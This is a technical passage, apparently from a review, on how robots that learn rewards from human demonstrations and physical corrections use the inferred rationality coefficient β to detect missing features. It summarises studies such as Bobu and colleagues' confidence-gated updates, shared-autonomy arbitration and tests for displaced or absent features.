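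In the last row, the choices are 2, 0 and 2. A learner with β fixed at 3 would conclude from them that θ is +1 with a probability of 99.8%, because two choices favour that weight and one opposes it. A learner that also infers β assigns a probability of only 56% to θ being +1, and 97% to β being low.

### Why the weights must have unit length

A low β would mean little if θ could have any length, because only their product affects the predictions. If the example also allowed a weight of 1/30, that weight with β = 3 would predict the same choices as a weight of 1 with β = 0.1. A middle choice would then fit two descriptions equally well. Either β is low and the feature explains the person badly, or β is high and the person follows the feature consistently but hardly cares about it.

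Fixing the length of θ at one removes the ambiguity. With a single feature, θ can only be +1 or −1. With several features, θ describes only their relative importance and β sets the overall strength, so β can be compared across different weightings. The restriction also excludes the all-zero vector, so the learner uses a low β to represent a person who cares about none of the known features.

Another way to fix the scale is to use a reward known in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration phase in which the person gives feedback according to a reward the robot already knows, and the robot picks the β that makes this feedback most likely. This β measures how consistent the person is when no feature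 is missing, which would be a useful baseline for judging whether a later β is low.

### Making the calculation feasible

For a robot arm, the denominator of the Boltzmann formula covers a continuum of possible paths. Bobu and colleagues replace it with a sum over 1,500 sampled trajectories. To generate these, they draw random weight vectors of length one and use a trajectory optimiser to find a good path for each. They say they cannot justify this sampling theoretically, though it works well in practice. The choice of samples matters because β measures how a demonstration compares with them. If most of the samples were poor, almost any sensible demonstration would beat their average and seem well explained.

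*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the sample affects the inferred weights. Twelve people demonstrated cup-carrying tasks on a robot arm, and the researchers computed each demonstration's posterior with ten different sets of alternative trajectories. In the laptop task, with 100 trajectories or fewer per set, the Boltzmann posteriors varied significantly more from set to set than those of a rival model that discounts near-duplicate paths. With 300 or 1,000 trajectories, the difference disappeared. For that task, 1,500 trajectories are probably enough, but in a task about keeping the cup away from the person's body, a difference appeared only at 1,000.

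The learner also needs a finite set of candidates. Bobu and colleagues let each of the three weights (speed, table and laptop) take the values 0, −0.5 or −1, scale the vectors to length one and drop duplicates, which leaves 19 weightings. They combine these with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The belief therefore has 171 cells, all equally probable at the start, and each demonstration updates every cell.

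No weight on this grid is positive. Someone who wants the cup carried high above the table would have a positive weight on distance from the table, so their demonstration could get a low β even though the feature is on the list. A low β is therefore evidence against only the candidates on the grid, and researchers need to check that the grid is wide enough before concluding that the features are inadequate. A wide grid soon requires a lot of computation. With three values per weight, ten features already give 59,049 combinations before duplicates are removed. Bobu and colleagues suggest sampling methods for larger problems.

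The last step is a threshold test. The learner raises a flag if

for every θ: argmax_β b′(β | θ) < ε,

that is, if the most probable β is below ε for every weighting. With ε = 1 in the three-path example, a middle choice raises the flag. Choosing the path with value 2 does not, because β = 3 is the more probable value for θ = +1.

No value of ε suits every task. Measuring all the features in centimetres instead of metres multiplies their totals by 100 and divides the fitted β by 100. Bobu and colleagues recommend setting ε with a few simulated demonstrations, some that the known features explain and some that they do not.

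### What happened with real demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues first tried the method on perfect simulated demonstrations. A demonstration of keeping the cup near the table led to the correct weighting and the highest β. A demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body left the belief spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β, because distance from the body was not among the three features. Since both demonstrations were perfect, the difference in β came entirely from the feature list.

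They then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand through the coffee-cup task. Each participant practised with the arm first. The researchers kept the robot's three features the same and varied what the participants had to prioritise.

When participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence. For the one demonstration that the researchers singled out, the belief peaked at β = 100 on the weighting that counts only the laptop. When all 12 were pooled, the belief peaked on the same weighting but at a β of about 1, because two participants came too close to the laptop. The pooled belief was nonetheless more concentrated on the correct weighting. More data can therefore concentrate the belief over θ while lowering the estimated β, so a threshold suited to single demonstrations may be too strict for a pooled set.

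When the participants had to keep the cup away from their own body, no weighting stood out and β was low for every weighting. Pooling the 12 demonstrations moved even more of the belief to the lowest values of β. When β is fixed, by contrast, more data of the same kind makes the learner more certain of a wrong weight.

Both results are as predicted, but they come from one task, 12 people and three features, too little to estimate how often the test would overlook a missing feature or raise a false alarm. The study also includes less favourable cases, in which a known feature stood in for the missing one or people found a known feature hard to demonstrate.

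### What a robot can do about low confidence

Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings. If the person and robot are doing a task together, such as carrying an object, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. This is the only response that can reveal the missing feature, but it interrupts the person, and the robot cannot name the feature it lacks. Both Merker and colleagues and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) develop targeted questions for an easier case, in which the feature is on the robot's list but the demonstrations give little information about its weight.

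If a robot is working near someone who occasionally pushes it, it can discard any push that fails the test and continue its task as before. This protects the weights from a misleading update but doesn't fix the problem that prompted the push, which may be that hot coffee was passing too close to the person's face.

The robot can also skip the yes-or-no decision and plan with the whole belief, choosing the trajectory with the highest expected reward, E[θᵀΦ(τ)]. If all the belief is at β = 0, the demonstration has not changed the belief about θ, so the robot plans as if it had never seen the demonstration. A variant multiplies each candidate's reward by its confidence β and maximises E[β θᵀΦ(τ)]. In the three-path example, a single choice of 2 gives the feature an average weight of 0.63 under the first rule and 1.76 under the second. After the choices 2, 0 and 2, the weights are 0.12 and 0.09.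 The second rule widens the gap between input that the feature explains and input that it does not, which matters when the feature competes with other terms in the reward.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, built a system that hands control back to the person and then asks for demonstrations. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot arm while the robot guesses the goal and helps. For each known goal or skill θ, the robot estimates

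β̂_θ = tk / (2 [R_θ(best path) − R_θ(path so far, then best completion)]),

where t is the number of steps so far and k the number of dimensions of the robot's action. The bracket is the reward that the person's path has already lost if θ is what they want. The person's share of control is min(1, 1/β̂) for the most probable θ, so they have full control whenever β̂ is 1 or less.

In one test, Zurek and colleagues steered the arm along the best path to a goal the robot did not know. Its belief in one of the two known goals quickly rose to 1, because that goal was less implausible than the other. A robot that based its help on this belief would have taken over completely and moved to the wrong place. Confidence in both known goals, however, stayed low enough to leave the person in full control.

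Eleven people then used the system in a simulator. On two tasks that the robot did not know, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with a standard assistance method that keeps β at 1. Each participant then gave five demonstrations per task, and the robot's help reduced effort compared with unassisted control once it used the rewards learned from these demonstrations. However, Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic user pursuing a known goal could look like someone with a new goal.

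### Comparison with other checks of model fit

Statisticians have more general ways to test whether a model fits. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) describes one called a *posterior predictive check*. One generates artificial data sets from the fitted model and computes how badly the model fits each one. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that fit at least as badly as the real data. A small p-value means the real data would be unusual if the model were right.

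Such a check can reveal that a person is following a consistent rule that the known feature cannot express, even when β suggests that they are choosing almost at random. Suppose the person in the three-path example picks the middle path five times in a row. The joint belief settles on β = 0.1, which describes the person as nearly random. But a nearly random person would pick the middle path five times in a row with a probability of only 0.4%, so a check that counts middle choices would reject even the low-β model.

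Bobu, Scobee and colleagues applied a test of this kind to the Boltzmann model itself. In an online experiment, people chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and a similar one to the right, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw two more paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, because it counts every extra path as a separate option, but 41% went left. A chi-square test rejected the model's prediction. A poor fit can therefore come from a wrong assumption about how people choose as well as from missing features, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β does not show which is responsible.

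More often, researchers test a learned reward on behaviour held out from training. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fits a reward to 35 driving trajectories and tests it on 15 others. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares two models by the probability they give to training and test trajectories. Such a comparison shows which model predicts better, but both could lack the same feature. Skalse and Abate also proved that very different rewards can produce almost the same behaviour, so good prediction does not guarantee a good reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a similar result, but also gives assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the assumed model of human behaviour.

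*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) compares two ways for a robot to decide when it has enough demonstrations. Under the held-out rule, the robot stops asking once its policy reproduces every action in a reserved set of demonstrations. Under the Bayesian rule, it draws rewards from the posterior, calculates how much its policy would lose under each, and stops when a high percentile of these losses is small enough. With 11 participants, the Bayesian rule required demonstrations in 22% of the states of a grid world, against 64% for the held-out rule, and participants rated the resulting policies about equally well.

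Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the person share features, and the Bayesian rule depends on this assumption. The rule evaluates the policy only under rewards the robot can represent, so if a feature is missing, the estimated loss can be close to zero while the real loss is large. The held-out rule uses more demonstrations, but it compares the policy with what the person did, so it can fail visibly when the person's actions depend on something the robot does not measure.

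## Scaling updates from physical corrections by confidence

A robot can compute a joint belief over θ and β after a demonstration ends. But a correction arrives while the arm is moving, so the robot has to interpret the push, update its weights and plan a new path within moments, ideally 60 times a second. Bobu and colleagues judged a grid over θ and β too slow for this, even with only a few continuous weights. Sampling alternative trajectories in advance would not help much, because each push modifies the current path, which changes with every update.

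Their solution is to estimate β first, without reference to θ, and then use the estimate to decide how far to move θ. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues published the first version of this method in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). The 2020 article reports the same two studies of corrections, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

### Measuring wasted effort

The method assumes that people care about the result of a push but also prefer not to push harder than necessary. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a push u is then

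P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(β(θᵀΦ(τ_corrected) − λ‖u‖²)),

where u is the vector of torques that the push exerts on the arm's joints, ‖u‖² is its squared size, and λ sets how much effort counts against the result.

To remove θ from this formula, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first chooses the feature totals the new path should have, and then a push that produces them. All pushes that produce the same totals have the same θᵀΦ, which cancels out when the robot compares them, so they differ only in effort. The robot can therefore search for the smallest push that would have changed the features in the same way:

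u* = the v that minimises ‖v‖², subject to Φ(τ_planned + μA⁻¹v) = Φ(τ_corrected).

The term μA⁻¹v bends the path smoothly, in the same way as the plain update. A standard optimiser solves the problem. It can return a bad answer from a poor starting guess, but starting from no push worked well.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's distance to the table. If the person presses the arm straight down, the smallest push that would have lowered the path as much, u*, is almost as large as the actual push, u. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the arm sinks a little, a much smaller downward push would have lowered the path by the same amount, so the person was probably not trying to lower the cup.

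Bobu and colleagues approximate the remaining integral with a Gaussian centred on u*, which gives

log P(u | β) ≈ (k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + constant.

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for an arm with seven joints. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The bracketed term, ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖², is the effort the person wasted. For example, let k = 7 and λ = 0.1, and let the person's push have ‖u‖² = 10. If the smallest equivalent push has ‖u*‖² = 9.5, the person wasted 0.5 and β̂ is 7 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 70. If ‖u*‖² is 2, the person wasted 8 and β̂ is about 4.4.

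As long as the table total changes in proportion to the push, u* is the part of u that points in the most effective direction, and the wasted effort is the squared size of the rest. A β̂ of 70 then corresponds to a push about 13 degrees off the most effective direction in the space of joint torques, and a β̂ of 4.4 corresponds to a push about 63 degrees off.

β̂ depends on the absolute amount of wasted effort, not the proportion. A gentle push with ‖u‖² = 1 and ‖u*‖² = 0.2 wastes 80% of its effort, the same proportion as the push that scored 4.4, but its β̂ is about 44. Under the Boltzmann model, small mistakes are common and large ones are rare, so a light push can seem well explained even when it is badly aimed.

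### From an estimate to a probability

A β̂ of 4.4 has no meaning until one knows what values ordinary pushes produce. Bobu and colleagues therefore collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct. They knew for each push whether a given feature list contained the feature in question, and recorded this as E = 1 (well explained) or E = 0 (poorly explained). They then fitted one chi-squared distribution to the β̂ values of each group. For a new push, Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities gives

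P(E = 1 | β̂) = P(β̂ | E = 1) / (P(β̂ | E = 1) + P(β̂ | E = 0)).

If a value near 70 is 19 times as likely among well-explained pushes as among poorly explained ones, the probability that the new push is well explained is 0.95. If a value near 4.4 is nine times as likely among the poorly explained ones, that probability is 0.10.

This comparison makes the choice of λ unimportant. Doubling λ halves every β̂, but it does so for the labelled pushes as well as the new one. (The 2018 version has no λ in its estimator at all.)

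People often change several features by accident, so Bobu and colleagues calculate β̂ separately for each known feature, using separately fitted distributions. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of features. However, the method assumes that each push is meant to change one feature, as Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose someone deliberately lowers the cup and moves it away from the laptop in one push, with half the squared effort going to each change. If ‖u‖² = 10, each feature has ‖u*‖² = 5 and a β̂ of only 7, even though the robot knows both features.

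### The gated update

The last step scales the change in the weights:

θ ← θ + α · g · (Φ(τ_corrected) − Φ(τ_planned)), with g = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀).

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate. It is the probability that the push is well explained, given both β̂ and the change in the features, ΔΦ = Φ(τ_corrected) − Φ(τ_planned). Its two parts are

- Γ₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) · exp(θᵀΔΦ)
- Γ₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) · c · exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

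Γ₁ uses the Boltzmann model, as the plain update does. Γ₀ treats the change in the features as random noise around the planned path, where ν sets how narrow the noise is and c is its normalising constant. Γ₁ depends on the new θ, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

If the robot is certain that the push is well explained, then Γ₀ is zero and g is 1, so the formula becomes the plain update. The plain update is therefore the special case in which the designer rules out a missing feature in advance. If the robot is certain that the push is poorly explained, g is 0 and the weights do not change.

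The figures below show how the gate affects the update from the earlier push, which lowered the table total by 0.9. They use α = 0.1, ν = 1 and an initial table weight of zero.

| P(E = 1 given β̂) | Gate g | Change in table weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain update) | 1.00 | −0.090 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.089 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.003 |

In the third row, the robot makes 31% of the full update, although β̂ alone gives a probability of 10%. Noise rarely produces a change as large as 0.9, so the size of the change is also evidence that the person meant it. A large accidental change can therefore pass the gate more easily than a small one.

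Bobu and colleagues show that Γ₀ shrinks to zero when ν is either very small or very large, and in both cases the robot learns from every push. They recommend using the labelled pushes to choose a value in between, so that poorly explained pushes hardly change θ and well-explained ones change it by a sensible amount. They had no automatic way of choosing ν.

### Straightening the cup

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a robot whose only adjustable feature is the distance to the table. The robot holds the cup at an angle, and the person repeatedly twists the arm to set the cup upright. Each twist also raises or lowers the arm slightly. With the plain update, the robot attributes each change in height to the person's preferences, so the table weight rises and falls, and the arm follows an oscillating path that the person must also correct. With the gate, β̂ is low for each twist,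 so the table weight barely changes and the path stays smooth. When the person instead pushes the arm down towards the table, both versions learn the correct weight.

Losey and colleagues counter unintended learning by updating one feature at a time. That would not solve this problem, because the table is the only feature their method could select. The gate allows for the possibility that the person meant none of the known features.

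*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity by changing the kind of input. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Since the arm's speed, posture and path stay the same, only the moved object can explain the edit. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, none of the models tested could learn from arm movements alone that the laptop was the object to avoid. When the examples moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned this. The researchers generated the examples themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would generate them.

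### Two studies with people

The labelled pushes came from 12 people. Each had to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its orientation while a seven-joint arm carried it along a fixed path. They intervened once per run, and the robot did not learn anything. Bobu and colleagues then calculated β̂ from the recordings for different sets of known features, so the same push could be well explained or poorly explained, depending on the set.

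β̂ was significantly higher for well-explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Poorly explained pushes had values close to zero, while the others varied widely, since some people pushed more accurately than others. Poorly explained pushes also changed the known features by a considerable amount, so a robot using the plain update would have learned from them.

A difference in averages does not show how often the robot would misjudge a single push. The F value implies that the distinction explains only about 2% of the variance in β̂ that the test's other factors do not. This figure may understate the separation, because β̂ is a reciprocal and a few nearly perfect pushes can dominate the variance.

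In the second study, the robot learned as it moved. The 12 participants were new, and none had used this robot before. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both the plain and the gated update, in random order and without knowing how either worked. Before each task, they saw the faulty path and the path they should teach, so everyone had the same goal. When the robot lacked the feature, they also had to correct any unwanted changes that its learning caused.

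The main measure was regret, here the difference between the feature totals of the desired and actual paths. Bobu and colleagues also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is longer if the weights move back and forth.

| Measure | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | lower with the gate (p = 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
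| Distance travelled by the weights | shorter with the gate (p = 0.0025) | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Regret is more informative than distance, because a robot that never learned anything would have the shortest possible distance. The results in the right-hand column are consistent with the gate doing no harm when the features are complete, but finding no difference does not prove that there is none, especially with only 12 participants.

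In the questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the gate (p = 0.0046), based on items such as whether they had to undo their own corrections. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). This makes sense, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright with either update.

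### Costs and limits

Scaling down an update when confidence is low, like discarding the push, keeps the robot from learning the wrong reward but doesn't teach it the right one, so the person has to push again the next time. If low-confidence pushes continue, the robot could ask the person to teach it a new feature, as later methods do.

The gate also needs labelled pushes for every known feature, and someone has to collect them by telling people what to correct. In the user study, the calibration data came from the same type of robot and the same kinds of correction as the test. Neither study shows how well the fitted distributions would transfer to a different arm, a different task or people who push differently. Lourenço and colleagues say the threshold between a small and a large β̂ has to be tuned offline.

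Both studies used only a few features. With more features, fitting them all at once becomes uninformative, because each feature adds a condition that u* must meet. Once there are as many independent features as joints, the only nearby push that meets every condition is the one the person made. The wasted effort is then zero, so every push seems perfectly explained. Calculating β̂ one feature at a time avoids this, but it misjudges pushes that are meant to change two features at once.

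Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) point out in *StROL* that a gate can also reject too much, since a robot that learns only from nearly efficient pushes may learn nothing from a very clumsy person. Their method trains a neural network in advance to adjust the plain update, using simulated people who push inaccurately and a prior over what people are likely to want. They compared it with the gated update and one-at-a-time updating in a study where twelve participants taught a robot arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. With the new method, participants spent less time correcting the robot and the regret was lower. With the other two, some participants corrected the robot for a long time with little success, and others gave up after a few pushes.

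The robot had every relevant feature in all three tasks, so this comparison shows the possible downside of gating when no feature is missing. It does not test gating with missing features, the situation Bobu and colleagues designed it for. The new method also had an advantage in two of the tasks because its prior included the preferences that participants had to teach. In simulations with a wrong prior, the new method did no better than the alternatives.

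The estimate β̂ also doesn't account for when a person intervenes. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to test whether this timing is informative. One of their models assumes that the person finds the robot's behaviour steadily worse until they intervene, and so prefers earlier moments to later ones. Comparing earlier moments with later ones helped to predict when people would intervene, while comparing the corrected path with the planned one was better for inferring the person's goal. A robot might therefore detect a missing feature partly from interventions that occur when none of its known features indicates a problem, but the study did not test this.

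### Deferring to the person

A year before the first version of the gate, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argued in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should check its feature list before overruling a person. In their model, a person gives the robot a series of orders, from which the robot infers the weights. The robot then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if that differs from the latest order. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, this robot can do better than one that always obeys.

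A missing feature can reverse this result. If an order makes sense only in light of the missing feature, the robot treats it as a mistake and overrules it. In simulations with ten possible actions per step, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have and could earn less reward than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is much safer than having too few.

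They also propose a test for missing features. After a single order, a robot that picks the most likely weights should almost always agree with the order, because some weighting usually makes the ordered action the best choice. The exception is an order for an action that no weighting makes best. If three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weighting makes the middle one best, just as no weighting favoured the middle path in the three-path example. Frequent orders of this kind suggest that a feature is missing.

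The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is noticeably below 100%, it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The test becomes weaker as the feature list grows, as does fitting all features to a push. With one feature and ten actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so the feature can't explain an order to take any other action. With nine or more independent features, each of the ten actions is best under some weighting, so any first order would be consistent with the robot's features even if an important one were missing.

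Obedience and gating protect against different problems. An obedient robot does what the person asks even if it doesn't understand why, whereas a gated robot protects its reward weights from the correction and yields to a push only while the push lasts.

The shared-autonomy system of Zurek and colleagues comes closer to obedience, because low confidence leaves the person in control. It estimates confidence with the same approximation used for β̂, but with lost reward in place of wasted effort and a constant added to the denominator to keep the estimate finite when the path is perfect. When the robot knew the goal, a non-inferiority test found that the method was worse than standard assistance by at most a small margin. This is stronger evidence of harmlessness than the absence of a significant difference.

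More recent systems also base the robot's share of control on confidence, but may measure it without β̂. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), a vision-language model infers the person's intent from the scene and their movements, and outputs a confidence in that inference. A second model generates the robot's own command, and its uncertainty is used to measure how well the robot can carry out the task. The robot's share of control depends on both measures. The paper calls the second one β, but it is unrelated to the Boltzmann model's β.

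## Telling a missing feature from noise, a correlated feature or a badly learned one

A low β means that the known features explain a person's input badly. A missing feature is only one possible reason. The person may have been clumsy, a known feature may be awkwardly defined or fit only the room where the robot learned it, or the robot may be wrong about what the person knew or could do. A missing feature also need not lower β at all, because a known one can stand in for it. These causes need different repairs, and a robot that asks for a new feature whenever β is low will waste people's time and fill its list with duplicates. (Underspecified features, which are on the list but whose weight the input says little about, are a separate problem.)

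### A known feature that stands in for the missing one

In their demonstration study, Bobu and colleagues also repeated the body-avoidance task with the person in a different position. The robot again had no feature for distance from the body, but this time some of the 12 paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. For one such path, the robot's belief peaked at a high β and a weighting that counts only the laptop, so β did not reveal that the robot had misread the demonstration.

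Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body. For one of these paths, every weighting was about equally probable and β was low, as it should be when a feature is missing. When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, the laptop weighting was still slightly more probable than the others, but its β was lower than when people were actually avoiding the laptop. The paths that broke the correlation therefore lowered the robot's confidence but did not rule out the wrong explanation.

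As the hypothesis space grows, an irrelevant feature is more likely to explain a person's choices by chance. Suppose a person chooses one of ten paths because it is the only one that stays clear of their face, and none of the robot's features relate to faces. A feature can still explain the choice if the chosen path has the highest or lowest value of that feature among the ten. If the person makes the same kind of choice in several layouts, the chosen path must have the highest value every time or the lowest value every time. The table gives the probability that at least one feature meets this condition by chance.

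| Unrelated features | 1 layout | 2 layouts | 3 layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 2% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 45% | 6% |

These figures count only rewards that depend on a single feature, and weighted mixtures would explain even more choices. Varying the layout helps rule out wrong explanations, and a richer hypothesis space requires more layouts. Repeating the demonstration in the same layout does not help, because a feature that fits the choice once fits it every time. Bobu and colleagues argue more generally that some reward in an expressive space can explain almost any single input, but that one wrong reward is less likely to explain all the inputs as they become more varied.

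A robot can test a feature it has just given weight, though it can't plan an experiment around one it doesn't have. For example, if the feature involves a laptop, someone can move the laptop to the other end of the table. If the person correcting the robot still steers the cup along the same path, the laptop was not the reason for that path. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* includes this kind of change in its evaluation. Participants correct a robot five times in a row, and the objects on the table change between corrections because behaviour that looks right in one layout can be wrong in the next.

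An instruction from the person can sometimes make a change of layout unnecessary. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer from the instruction which parts of the state are relevant, and penalises the learned reward for varying with the other parts. An instruction that mentions only the person's body would be evidence against the laptop explanation.

### Noise and features that are hard to demonstrate

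People can also produce a low β when the robot has the right feature. Bobu and colleagues' table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path. Suppose the cup starts one metre above the table and the robot measures its height at 11 evenly spaced points. Dropping the cup to the table immediately after the first point gives a total of 1, and keeping it at one metre until the last point gives 10. Lowering it evenly gives 5.5, halfway between the two.

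Most participants lowered the cup gradually, presumably because it felt more natural than pushing it straight down. Their demonstrations looked mediocre by the robot's measure. Bobu and colleagues singled out one demonstration, for which several weightings that favoured the table were somewhat more probable than the rest, with no clear peak. When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, the belief settled on the correct weighting at a reasonably high β.

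Pooling had the opposite effect in the original body-avoidance task, where it moved more of the belief to the lowest values of β. The effects differ because log-probabilities add up across demonstrations. If people are trying to follow a known feature, even imperfectly, its weighting fits most demonstrations slightly better than other weightings do, and these small advantages accumulate, whereas no weighting fits consistently better if people are following something unrelated to the known features. A known feature that correlates with the missing one also fits consistently better, so pooling separates noise from a missing feature only if the demonstrations come from varied layouts.

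A calibration task with a known reward can also help. If β is high on that task and low only when the cup passes the person's chair, clumsiness is a poor explanation for the low β.

When a feature's definition causes the problem, the designer should change the definition instead of adding a feature. Counting only the last five of the 11 points would give the gradual path a total of 1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest path to 4 for the highest. Some features are hard to demonstrate under any definition. Bobu and colleagues mention a system's total energy use and features learned by complex function approximators such as neural networks. A person may not know how to move an arm to lower a neural network's output.

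### A feature that does not carry over to a new layout

A learned feature can also be right for one arrangement of a room and wrong for another. Lourenço and colleagues consider features that depend on the positions of the robot and all the objects around it. Suppose a vase stood on a laptop while the robot learned to keep coffee away from that spot. The robot would know which area to avoid, but not whether the laptop or the vase was the reason. If someone then moved the laptop, the feature would still have high values around the old position and be zero around the new one.

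The person now pushes the arm away from the laptop in its new place. None of the known features changes, so the smallest push with the same effect on them is no push at all. All of the person's effort counts as wasted, and β̂ is low, just as it would be if the robot had never learned about laptops. Lourenço and colleagues separate the two cases by checking whether the push would have made sense at the laptop's old position:

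1. The robot calculates how far the laptop has moved, Δ, and plans with its old features. If nobody corrects it, or if β̂ is high for the corrections it receives, it keeps the features and at most updates their weights.
2. If β̂ is low, it shifts both the planned path and the corrected path by Δ, so that they pass the laptop's old position in the same way as they passed the new one.
3. For each feature, it finds the smallest push u*_Δ that would have changed the feature by the same amount on the shifted paths, and uses it in place of u* to calculate a new confidence, β̂_Δ.
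4. If β̂_Δ is high for a feature, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the laptop. It copies the feature's values from around the old position to the corresponding states around the new one.
5. If β̂_Δ is low for every feature, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person for data to learn it.

Lourenço and colleagues call step 4 data augmentation because it adds feature values for states absent from the feature's training data. The robot then reuses the same push to update the weights, this time with the repaired feature.

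The demonstration used a simulated seven-joint arm, with a black rectangle as the laptop, a white cube as the vase, and pushes applied with a cursor. Near the laptop's new position, both features totaled zero before and after the push. On the shifted paths, the push lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero. The smallest equivalent push therefore equaled the actual push for the laptop feature and was zero for the vase feature. With the earlier example's values (k = 7, λ = 0.1 and ‖u‖² = 10), β̂_Δ is 3.5 for the vase but has no upper limit for the laptop, because the person wasted no effort. The robot correctly attached the feature to the laptop.

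This is one worked scenario with two features. Lourenço and colleagues give no error rates, so the scenario shows that the calculation can work but not how reliable it is. Like β̂, β̂_Δ relies on one feature per push and a threshold tuned in advance. If the robot doesn't know which object moved, it has to try several values of Δ, which makes a wrong match more likely.

The test can also mistake a missing feature for a displaced one. Suppose the person sits down beside the laptop's new position and pushes the cup away from their face. On the shifted paths, the same push moves the cup away from where the laptop used to be, so β̂_Δ can be high for the laptop feature even though the person was not thinking about the laptop. This is the same correlation problem as before, and a push in a different layout would again expose it.

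The alternative is to learn a new feature each time an object moves. Lourenço and colleagues warn that the list of features would then grow without limit and produce more spurious correlations, as in the table of unrelated features above. They do let the robot add a feature when an unfamiliar object such as a mobile phone appears. The robot can copy the laptop feature to the phone's position and wait for corrections to confirm or contradict the guess. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* classes a feature that covers laptops but not other electronics as a fault of abstraction, distinct from a missing feature.

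### Information that the person had and the data lack

In the cases so far, the robot's state contained the relevant information, and the robot lacked only a suitable feature. Sometimes the state doesn't contain that information at all. For example, if nobody recorded a patient's blood pressure, no function of the recorded data can serve as a blood-pressure feature.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors always choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and treatment B for everyone else. Without the blood-pressure readings, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. But the doctors could equally have been right every time and the records incomplete. The data fit both explanations,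 so the choice between them depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the records more.

Benac and colleagues trust the doctors. They look for the smallest amount of extra information that would make the recorded decisions appear optimal. Each trajectory n (one patient's stay, for example) gets a set of numbers zₙ that stands in for whatever the records omit, and the method solves

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σₙ,ₜ d(aₙₜ, π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ.

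Here xₙₜ is the recorded state, aₙₜ the action taken, π* the optimal policy for the learned reward, d the mismatch between the action and that policy, and ζ the mismatch the analyst will tolerate. When every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

The size of zₙ would mean nothing if the reward could multiply it by any factor, for the same reason that β means nothing unless θ has a fixed length. Benac and colleagues therefore fix how zₙ enters the reward:

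r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ exp(−‖x − μₖ‖² / 2σ²) · zₙ,ₖ,ₐ.

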